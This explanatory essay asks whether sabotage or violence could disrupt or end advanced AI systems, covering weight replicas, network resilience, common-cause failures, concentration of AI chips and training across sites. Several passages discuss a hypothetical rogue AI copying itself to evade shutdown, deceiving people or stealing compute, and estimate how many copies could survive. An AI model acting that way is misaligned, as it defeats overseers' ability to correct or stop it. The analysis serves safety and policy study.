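# Would Physical Sabotage or Random Violence Threaten Advanced AI Systems?

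## What would it mean to threaten an AI system physically?

A physical attack on an AI system targets the things and people it depends on: the buildings that house its computers, the computers themselves, their supply of power and spare parts, or the staff who build and run it. A cyberattack may have the same aim but works through software. Saboteurs choose a target for the effect on the system, whereas random violence hits whatever or whoever is within reach. Attacks of this kind by states were largely speculative until 2026, when armed forces began to hit data centres. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war, with consequences for AI and everyday online services.

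Recognising damage to a building is easier than deciding whether it amounts to damage to an AI, which depends on what an AI system consists of.

### The file and the machines

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a learned strength, called a weight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which together hold what it has learned. In practice, the weights are a file. An older VentureBeat article, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, put the file for Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary home computer drive.

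Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer feeds the network a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage uses the most computation and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model with less computation and more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown roughly 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

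Inference, which means running the trained model to get an answer or an action, also takes a great deal of hardware. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and newer "reasoning" systems need more computation per question because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

That hardware and the processing it provides are called compute. Its typical component is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. GPUs suit AI better than ordinary processors because they perform many calculations at once, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Developers and cloud companies install the chips in data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and network connections to keep thousands of computers working.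 Some data centres host ordinary services such as email and payments, some exist only for AI, and some do both. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that data centres are large, immobile, expensive and slow to build, whatever their use.

To run a model, an operator loads a copy of its weights from a file into the memory of a group of chips. A fire that destroys those chips destroys the running copy, but not copies of the file stored elsewhere. A replica is a stored or running copy of the same model or data in another place. A stored replica does nothing until somebody finds enough suitable chips, loads the file and supplies the surrounding software. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, content filters, web access and other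 components. Those additions are also mostly software, so an operator can copy them too, but cannot copy chips or experienced engineers this way.

The number of copies of a model varies enormously. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, and the developer decides where the weights are kept, while the developer of an open model publishes the weights. The USCC notes that the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had over 100,000 derivatives on a single sharing site by the end of 2025. Derivatives are modified versions rather than exact copies, but the figure suggests how widely published weights can spread. Closed models can also be copied through theft. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the owner may not know that another copy exists.

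Protecting an AI model's weights from theft can conflict with protecting them from physical destruction. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, treats the weights as the thing to protect because they encode the core intelligence of an AI, and it focuses on theft. The risk of theft gives a company a reason to keep few copies in few places, while the risk of fire or bombs gives it a reason to keep many copies in many places.

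### Four things an attack might achieve

"Threatening an AI system" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much an attacker would have to destroy.

An outage is an interruption. The service stops, and it resumes once the operator has moved the work elsewhere or restored the site. A loss of capacity lasts longer: the service goes on, but with fewer chips, so that it serves fewer people, or serves them more slowly or at greater cost, until the operator replaces the hardware. A delay to future models occurs when the attack removes compute, or people, that the developer needed for the next round of training. The existing model may carry on undisturbed all the while. The permanent end of a system requires that no usable replica survives anywhere and that nobody trains the model again. (A company might also withdraw a model after an attack, but then the company's decision ends it,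 and the company could reverse that decision.)

Suppose a company spreads inference evenly over ten sites and normally uses 85 per cent of its total capacity. If it loses one site, 90 per cent remains, and users may notice only a short outage while the company reroutes traffic. If it loses three, 70 per cent remains, and the company must turn away or postpone nearly a fifth of its usual work. If it loses all ten, the service stops, but the model still exists if an intact copy of the weights is stored elsewhere, and the company then needs chips to run it. Real operators' sites differ in size, and their spare capacity may be unsuitable for the work, but stopping the service would still be harder than disrupting it, and eliminating the model harder still.

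Something close to the first step of this example happened in Kyiv on 23 September 2026, when a Russian attack destroyed a data centre belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. The attack disrupted the service but did not end it. According to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of an article for *Scientific American*, the attack affected only about one customer in twenty, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian sites.

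MiroHost is not an AI company, and capacity for hosting websites is far easier to reserve than capacity for running a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. But if the building had held a model's weights, a replica in Poland would have preserved them just as well as it preserved a customer's web pages. Data with no copy elsewhere can be lost. After the 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, most customers resumed work elsewhere, but Amazon could not restore data that existed only at two of the sites. Mint's *Decoded* uses this case to distinguish restoring a service from recovering the information it held. Whether a model is permanently lost depends on recovering the information.

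Destroying chips can delay AI development even if copies of the weights survive, because the copies cannot replace the chips needed to train the next model. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, which held supercomputers built on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the strikes will probably set Russian AI back further but have minimal effect on the global race, in which Russia is well behind. Mint calls the long-term effect on Russia's capabilities uncertain. Any delay would come from the scarcity of the hardware and could occur even if no model was lost.

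The main threat from violence against people is also delay. Developers need specialised labour to produce a new model, so losing staff could in principle slow that work, but it would not erase the files of existing models.

### Three kinds of attacker, three kinds of AI

Studies of weight theft rank attackers by their means. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, summarises that study in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes a scale from opportunistic criminals seeking money to highly resourced state operations. Three broader categories are enough for physical attacks. Individuals and small groups have little money, little time and access to few places. Organised saboteurs can plan and fund attacks and act repeatedly or in several places, with or without government backing. States have armed forces and intelligence services, and can keep up a campaign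 against many sites across borders. The categories reflect reach and persistence more than motive, since a small group may want to end advanced AI altogether and a state may want only an outage.

The targeted AI also comes in three kinds. The familiar kind is company-run AI, which is operated by a developer or cloud provider that knows where it runs and can switch it off. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026).

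An AI that has spread beyond control runs on machines its developer does not command, and resists or evades attempts to remove it. Official definitions of loss of control cover only part of this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, quotes two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control. Neither definition specifies where the AI runs, so both could apply to an AI confined to a single building, where force might be a fairly simple remedy.

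In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss-of-control event, in which AI operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. He separately assumes that the AI is, or is likely to become, globally distributed, because he wants to study extreme cases. He also supposes that such an AI might survive and function without human maintainers, which is a much larger assumption. An AI hidden on a million computers still depends on people to generate electricity and replace broken parts unless it is self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could survive, repair themselves and grow with no human labour.

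Of these three, only company-run AI exists today in the full sense, and all three attackers can threaten it. States have done so openly. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the fences, controlled entrances and cameras that data centres have long used against spies and saboteurs on the ground, so operators evidently took lesser attackers seriously well before any air force targeted them.

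The spread of AI beyond human control is only partly hypothetical. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from published weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly. But people install these copies and pay for the machines that run them. No AI is known to have kept itself running around the world despite determined efforts to remove it, and researchers study that possibility through scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants, playing senior American security officials, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Self-sufficient AI is even more remote, because nobody has built the robots, factories and power supply it would need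 to do without people.

The purpose of force also differs between these cases. An attacker of company-run AI is a criminal, a saboteur or a hostile state, whereas a government might attack a rogue AI to defend its own population. The published work concentrates on this second possibility. Vermeer examines only measures that could have global reach and that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice, which excludes attacks by individuals or small groups.

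### Two intuitions

People who think about these cases tend to start from one of two convictions, and each has something solid behind it.

AI depends on data centres, which can be physically attacked. Kahn remarks that the industry talks about "the cloud" as something untouchable, although the data centres behind it have addresses. Greater intelligence does not obviously change this. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* argues that even superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It would still need chips and the power to run them. If chips are scarce and data centres take years to build, destroying enough of them would cause a loss that backup files could not quickly undo.

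The other is that AI is software, and software can be copied. Vox concludes that turning off a misbehaving AI would probably fail in the worst cases, because a rogue AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would copy itself to whatever servers it could reach. On this view, an attack on a data centre could badly harm the facility and everyone who relied on it, but the AI would survive in copies elsewhere.

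A defender of the first conviction will reply that a book needs only a reader, whereas a frontier model needs a large and costly installation to do anything. A defender of the second can answer that running a model takes far less hardware than training it did, and that the world contains many chips that no single attacker could reach. Both points are correct, but neither settles the disagreement, which is partly about how much compute a surviving copy would need to be useful or dangerous, how much would be left after an attack, and how quickly its operators, or the AI itself, could get hold of it.

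## Why does random damage do less than aimed damage?

How much of an AI's hardware survives an attack depends on how many sites the attacker destroys and which ones. Engineers and physicists first studied this problem in communication networks. They model a network as nodes (stations, computers or whole smaller networks) joined by links, remove some of them, and measure what still works. Their results apply only partly to AI, because an AI service needs processing as well as communication, but they explain when an attacker gains by choosing targets.

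### Baran's grid

In *On Distributed Communications*, the RAND engineer Paul Baran (1964) asked how several hundred communication stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack. If every station connects only to a single centre, losing that centre ends all communication. Baran proposed a grid in which each station links to its neighbours, so a message can take many routes.

Baran simulated a grid of 324 stations and varied the chance that an attack destroyed each station, the chance that each link failed, and the redundancy level, which is the ratio of the number of links to the smallest number that could join all the stations. At level one, the loss of any link splits the network. He counted a station as a survivor only if it was still in contact with the largest surviving group, so an undamaged station cut off from that group counted as lost.

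If an attack destroys half the stations, no wiring can keep more than half connected, so Baran looked at the further loss from broken connections. At a redundancy level of about three, this further loss was negligible even under extremely heavy attack. Levels of three or four were enough for the worst damage he considered, and adding more links helped little. As long as all the stations worked, the network also suffered little when its links were out of order half the time. But it withstood increasing damage only up to a certain level and then deteriorated rapidly, so its good performance under moderate damage is weak evidence of how it would perform under heavier damage.

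Baran knew that an enemy would not strike at random. He considered a raid meant to cut a network in two by destroying a line of 32 links. If each weapon had a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, the raid would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, for a better than 90 per cent chance of success. Even then, the largest surviving group could contain almost half the stations, and the raid would fail if the attacker misjudged the layout or the weapons. Baran therefore took as his worst case an attack that gave every station the same chance of destruction. Statistically this is random damage, and it is a reasonable worst case for a grid because the stations are nearly all alike, so an attacker gains little by choosing among them.

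CircleID's *The Fragile Network* says the computer scientists behind ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, mainly wanted to share time on expensive machines. It rejects as a myth the popular story that the internet was built to survive a nuclear war. Researchers therefore have to measure the internet's resistance to damage rather than infer it from Baran's design.

### Networks with hubs

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They placed the links in one at random, so most nodes had a similar number of connections. They built the other by adding one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many connections. This produced a "scale-free" network, in which a few hubs have a great many links and most nodes have very few.

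They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between any two nodes. In the evenly wired network, the method of removal made no substantial difference. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5 per cent of the nodes left the average path length unchanged, whereas removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled it. Random removal seldom hits a hub because hubs are rare.

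Albert and colleagues found the same contrast in real data. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5 per cent had no effect on the average path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it. The network broke into fragments when they removed about 3 per cent of nodes, starting with the best connected. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart when they removed about 7 per cent in the same order. According to a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, food webs also tolerate the random loss of most species but collapse after losing the best-connected fifth.

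If this held for the internet's physical equipment, a fairly small number of well-chosen attacks could break up the network. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the equipment is not arranged like this. A router, the machine that passes traffic on, can handle only so much data, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so network companies merge many users' traffic before sending it across a country. As a result, the routers with the most connections sit at the edge of the network, near the users, and the core consists of routers with a few very fast links. Abilene, an American academic network that published its exact layout, joined 11 cities in this way and had no hubs in its core.

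Doyle and colleagues built two small model networks with the same distribution of connections per node. The first had its hubs at the centre, and the second, which resembled Abilene, could carry more than a hundred times as much traffic. They then removed routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss would do the most harm, let the traffic reroute, and measured how much still got through. The first network was fragile, but the second held up well and, even after substantial damage, carried more traffic than the first had when intact. A longer companion paper, *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, also disputes the evidence that routers follow the scale-free pattern. The usual measuring tool gives misleading readings, and the pattern disappears from one much-cited data set when two suspect nodes are left out.

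The disagreement is partly about what a node is. In the internet map of Albert and colleagues, each node is a whole network under one administration, which may have equipment in many cities, so no single fire or bomb could remove one. The routers in the reply are much closer to something a physical attack could destroy, which makes the reply more relevant to sabotage. Aiming could still do more damage in the reply's Abilene-like network, where the worst-case routers were the sparsely connected ones in the core. An attacker gains from aiming when some nodes matter much more than others and he knows which they are, but he may choose the wrong ones if he goes by the number of connections.

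### Capacity instead of connections

A simpler model is enough for processing capacity. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sites, the largest 20 hold half the total capacity. Those 20 hold an average of 2.5 per cent each, and the other 980 hold an average of about 0.05 per cent each.

If a disaster destroys 20 of the 1,000 sites at random, it removes 2 per cent of the capacity on average. In about two cases out of three, it misses all the large sites and removes only about 1 per cent. The average is higher because the disaster sometimes hits one or more large sites. An attacker who destroys the 20 largest sites removes 50 per cent. A random disaster would have to destroy 500 sites to remove that much on average.

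The difference comes entirely from the uneven sizes. If all 1,000 sites were equal, any 20 of them would account for 2 per cent, and aiming would make no difference. The attacker also needs accurate information and the means to reach the large sites, which may be better guarded. An attacker who correctly identifies ten of the large sites and hits ten small ones instead of the rest removes about 25.5 per cent, which is about half of what perfect knowledge would have achieved but more than twelve times the random average.

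If these sites, like the ten in the earlier example, normally run at 85 per cent of capacity, a 2 per cent loss need not affect the service once the operator has moved the work, but a 50 per cent loss leaves the surviving sites able to do only about three-fifths of the usual work.

Random violence usually hits whatever is near the attacker rather than a statistically random set of targets, so it may do more or less harm than the average suggests, depending on what is there. How closely real AI hardware resembles the invented 1,000 sites is a separate, empirical question.

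### Copies that fail together

Destroying a site removes its share of computing capacity, but a model's weights survive as long as one stored copy does. If a company keeps three copies, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost over some period, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Each further copy divides that risk by ten. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, described this effect, which requires the damage to each element to be independent, as "an exponential payoff for a linear increase of added elements".

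The condition matters a great deal. Add a 2 per cent chance of a single event that destroys all three copies together. The total risk is then 2 per cent, plus 0.1 per cent of the remaining 98 per cent, or about 2.1 per cent. This is 21 times the earlier figure, and further copies hardly reduce it:

| Number of copies | Chance of losing all, independent losses only | Chance of losing all, with a 2% shared event added |
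|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one event disables several supposedly independent backups at once. A model's weights could be lost this way in a fire at the one building that holds every copy, or through a mistaken command that deletes them all. A company with three copies reduces its risk far more by keeping them apart than by making a fourth. Halving the chance of the shared event lowers the total chance of losing every copy to about 1.1 per cent. No number of extra copies exposed to the same event could lower it that far.

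Measurements from working systems suggest that shared causes of failure are common. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) reports on a year of storage machine failures in tens of Google clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. It grouped failures that began within two minutes of one another and found that 37 per cent were in a group of at least two. Only 3 per cent of the groups of ten or more had every machine in a different rack, the cabinet in which machines share power and network equipment. *Tiered Replication*, another study of storage systems, concludes that two copies of data are enough to protect against independent failures, but three are not enough against correlated ones.

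Nuclear engineers have recorded the problem for much longer, because reactors depend on duplicate safety equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of failures in which one cause disables several similar components. For one class of motor-driven pump, a shared cause disables two pumps in about 1.1 per cent of failures. Among failures with environmental causes, which include fire and impact, the share is about 3.5 per cent.

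Even if only 1 per cent of failures disable both pumps in a pair, the pair becomes much less reliable. Suppose that each pump fails once in a thousand starts. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million starts. With that 1 per cent, both fail together about twenty times in a million. Such events have become rarer, though. Ma and colleagues count about 33 a year in American plants between 1997 and 2001, and about three a year between 2017 and 2020.

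All these figures come from ordinary operation, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack. James Hamilton points out in his blog post on the Google study that past failures help explain common breakdowns, including correlated ones, but not very rare events such as a terrorist attack. An attacker who wants to eliminate a model and knows where its copies are will go after all the ones he can reach, so any losses will share a common cause. A state at war might strike copies in several countries, whereas someone with access to one building threatens only the copies inside it.

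Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres built to fail independently of the other zones. This separation should contain a fire or a local power fault, but it offers much less protection against a war that covers the whole region.

The arithmetic also leaves out repair. *Efficient Replica Maintenance* (Chun et al., 2006) argues that the main goal should be to create new copies faster than failures destroy them. Extra copies help with a burst of losses but not with a higher average rate of loss. Suppose an attacker destroys one copy a week. An owner who starts with three copies and replaces each loss within a day will always have at least two. If each replacement takes a month, he will have none left after three weeks, and starting with six would only delay that. The owner of a model's weights has the advantage as long as he has safe places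 to store them, because he can copy a file far more quickly than anyone can rebuild a data centre.

### What rerouting needs

An operator can restore a service from any one surviving replica, but has to move the work to other machines. This requires spare capacity, working links, current copies, and a person or program to restart the service, and the move fails if any of these is missing. If each of the four had an independent 95 per cent chance of being available, the move would succeed only about 81 per cent of the time.

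Spare capacity limits what rerouting can achieve. An operator with two equal sites, for example, can absorb the loss of one only if it normally uses no more than half its total capacity. In Baran's preliminary simulations, traffic could fill about half the capacity of the links before messages had to take much longer routes. Under heavier loads the network held back new traffic, and he expected that a station able to send 1.5 million bits a second in quiet times might be limited to 0.5 million.

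The internet has had plenty of spare capacity. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks*, a 2007 survey, cites research that found more than 94 per cent of capacity unused on one map of the internet's routers, mainly because traffic fluctuates so much. AI operators have less reason to leave expensive chips idle, and ordinary web servers can't replace them. Spare capacity can also run out if every company that lost a site turns to the same cloud provider at once.

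Baran compared two policies for choosing routes between stations. Under the first, the planner chose three separate routes between each pair of stations in advance. Communication suffered badly even when stations or links were only slightly unreliable, because every part of at least one chosen route had to work. Under the second, the network looked for any route that remained after the damage, and it did far better. The same reasoning favours an AI operator that can use whichever sites survive over one whose plan names a single backup. A data centre that loses its connection can't serve its users, but unlike a destroyed one, it can return to service as soon as engineers restore the link.

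How current a copy must be depends on what it contains. A finished model's weights do not change, so a copy made last month is as good as one made today. Customer records and the state of an unfinished training run change constantly, and a failure can erase anything added since the last copy. Copying continuously reduces this loss, but it can also spread an error or a mistaken deletion to every replica. When copies went missing, the Google system that Ford and colleagues studied typically waited 15 minutes before rebuilding them, because over 90 per cent of interruptions ended sooner and rebuilding early wasted resources. During the wait, the data had fewer copies than intended.

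Restarting can be automatic. Baran's network design had no central control point, and each station learned the best routes from the messages that passed through it. In a simulation, 49 stations that started with no information were routing traffic efficiently within half a second of simulated time. Moving a frontier model to unfamiliar machines takes more work and may require access keys, supporting software and engineers who know the system. If these were all at the destroyed site, spare chips elsewhere may go unused for some time.

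A control system that is damaged but keeps running may be worse than one that stops. Doyle and colleagues attribute the internet's resilience to its protocols and constant feedback more than to simple redundancy. This design lets the internet work around components that "fail off", or disappear, but leaves it extremely fragile to components that "fail on", such as those an intruder has taken over. Similarly, a damaged control system could prolong an outage by continuing to send requests to a burnt-out data centre, even if the surviving sites had enough capacity to end the outage.

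## How concentrated is the hardware that advanced AI needs?

In the invented set of 1,000 sites, the largest 20 held half the capacity. Real AI hardware seems to be spread more evenly across buildings than that, but a few companies own most of it.

Most of the available figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports, building permits and satellite images. Because chips differ in speed, it counts them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip designed by the American company Nvidia. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

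### Owners, countries and sites

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total sold to about 60 million by the end of that year. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million for August 2026. This seems lower, but it counts individual chips, and a recent chip has more computing power than an H100.

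Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the total, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Ownership has become more concentrated since the start of 2024, when the five held 63 per cent by Epoch AI's count.

The split by country is less certain. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that cites Epoch AI, gives the United States about 75 per cent, China 15 per cent, the European Union less than 5 per cent and everyone else 5 per cent. Epoch AI's own ownership data put Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling can hardly explain the whole gap, which is equivalent to about two million H100s, because Epoch AI cites an estimate of only a little over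 100,000 smuggled chips for 2024. Epoch AI's own figure is probably the better guide to what Chinese companies own, because its method is published.

Neither figure shows exactly where the hardware is, which is what matters in a physical attack. American companies also build data centres abroad, and those hit in the Gulf in 2026 belonged to Amazon. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites Oxford research that found data centres suitable for advanced AI in only 32 countries.

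Individual sites hold much smaller shares than companies do. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. They averaged about half a per cent each, compared with 2.5 per cent for each large site in the invented example. The real concentration could be somewhat higher, because the sites Epoch AI has been able to trace may not be the 86 largest.

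The five largest sites together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count. If the world total has grown as expected, that is roughly a tenth of it, and the largest site alone has about 3 per cent, up from just under 2 per cent in late 2025. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but its share has risen only modestly because the world's stock has grown almost as fast.

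A single developer is more exposed to the loss of a few facilities than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (1 to 2.5 million for DeepMind), but together the five probably used between two-fifths and half of the AI compute running at the time. One of them had about nine-tenths of its compute in two facilities, but losing both would have removed only about 4 per cent of the world's running AI hardware.

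### Why training gathers chips in one place

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. An operator can spread inference across continents because one user's question does not depend on another's. Training a frontier model is harder to spread out because it is a single calculation in which every part depends on the rest.

NVIDIA describes the difficulty of running DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, or weights, across many chips. The model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), but these may sit on many different chips. At each layer spread across chips in this way, the chips must send every token to the parameters it needs and collect the results before continuing. A small delay therefore recurs at each of these layers in every training step. In NVIDIA's latest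 racks, each of 72 chips can exchange 1.8 terabytes of data a second with the others, but only about 0.1 terabytes a second with chips outside the rack. NVIDIA sells this equipment and has an interest in the argument, but the need for fast connections explains why developers have put tens of thousands of chips side by side.

Training across several sites usually relies on data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own portion of the training data. Most of the heavy data traffic stays inside each site, but at every step the sites must combine their proposed changes to the weights so that all the copies stay the same.

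Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates the bandwidth needed for a hypothetical training run that draws 10 gigawatts and is split among 23 sites on a fibre-optic network 4,800 km long. Each step takes about five seconds of computation, so the sites must synchronise within a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5 per cent. A signal can cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so the volume of data is a greater constraint than distance. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of one modern transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

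Cost does not force companies to train in one place, but Epoch AI expected them to prefer a single campus for as long as they could find enough power for it, because long links complicate the engineering and add points of failure. In a conventional training run across 23 sites, sabotage that disables any one site can stop the other 22 until engineers reorganise the work.

Newer methods reduce that dependence. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If they combine them every 500 steps instead of after every step, they send 500 times less data in total. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out that peak traffic does not fall, because each site still sends its whole update at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the original method, sends the update in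 pieces. But going from one site to eight with DiLoCo lowers the model's quality about as much as losing a third of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Even with Streaming DiLoCo, the sites must stay in step, so one slow or broken site can hold up the others. Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites exchange updates without waiting for one another. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다* reports that Google DeepMind used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. When the engineers deliberately caused hardware failures, training continued, and the failed units rejoined after they recovered.

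Suppose four equal regions are 60 days from finishing a training run when one is destroyed. If they train in lockstep, all work stops until engineers restart the run without the lost region. If they are decoupled, the other three continue at three-quarters of the speed and finish in about 80 days. The Google DeepMind test supports the decoupled case only for a small model, with less than a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, and for brief failures rather than the permanent loss of a region.

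As of late 2026, the largest companies routinely train models in several buildings at once. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Meta has trained models on the first stage of a cluster that covers several buildings, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. A single event could still disable all the buildings in such a cluster. Most public evidence of training over longer distances comes from tests. NVIDIA tried training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join whole campuses and regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, from November 2026.

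Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. By December 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute that went into leading models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that their organisers could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

### How many chips one copy needs

Running a finished model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights, on chips connected by a fast network. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine are enough to hold the weights. But the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and these chips usually come in servers of eight, so 16 is a more realistic number. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would let an operator fit the model on one server,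 with some loss of accuracy.

Larger models need more chips to run. When Epoch AI planned its 23-site run, the largest model whose details it knew was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters would fill the memory of 50 H100s, and a running copy would need about 64 to allow for working memory. Newer chips hold more, so a copy needs fewer of them. Even 64 is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips used for training.

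### Counting the copies that could survive

A simple formula gives the number of copies that an AI could still run after an attack:

copies = C × s × f / k

C is the number of suitable chips in the world, s is the share that survives, f is the share of the survivors that the AI can obtain, and k is the number of chips one copy needs. If there are 20 million chips, 10 per cent survive, the AI can obtain 1 per cent of those, and each copy needs 64, then the AI can run 20,000 / 64, or about 310 copies.

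Some of these inputs can be estimated. C lies between the 12 million H100-equivalents that may have been running at the end of 2025 and the 60 million that companies may have sold by the end of 2026. Reasonable values for k are 16 and 64. The surviving share depends on the attack. Losing all 86 sites in Epoch AI's database would be a far larger disaster than any so far, and it would leave about 56 per cent.

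Nobody has measured f, the share of the world's AI compute that a rogue AI could obtain. Networks in which people pool their chips to train models over the internet offer a rough comparison. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest such network was about 300 times smaller than a frontier data centre. The largest data centres each had less than 2 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the network's share was about 0.007 per cent. The Bitcoin network is far larger, with equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site with perhaps 2 per cent of the world's compute. People joined these networks willingly, to make money or to support the project. A rogue AI might have to deceive people or steal compute, so its share could be lower, or higher if it were very good at either.

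Changing one input at a time from the original example gives these results:

| Input | Range | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, total chips | 12 million to 60 million | 190 to 940 | 5 times |
| s, share surviving | 10% to 56% | 310 to 1,750 | 6 times |
| f, share obtainable | 0.007% to 2% | 2 to 630 | nearly 300 times |
| k, chips per copy | 64 to 16 | 310 to 1,250 | 4 times |

Doubling C, s or f, or halving k, doubles the number of copies, but the share of chips that the AI can obtain (f) matters most because it is by far the least certain input. With 16 million chips, 56 per cent of them surviving and 16 needed per copy, the formula gives about 40 copies at the low value of f and about 11,000 at the high one.

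By the same formula, no copy could run if s fell below k / (C × f). In the original example that threshold is 0.032 per cent, so an attacker would have to destroy more than 99.96 per cent of the world's AI chips. If the AI could obtain only 0.007 per cent of the surviving chips, destroying about 95 per cent would be enough. Making chips harder for an unauthorised AI to obtain, for example by checking who rents them, reduces the number of copies just as destroying chips does, but without interrupting service for everyone else.

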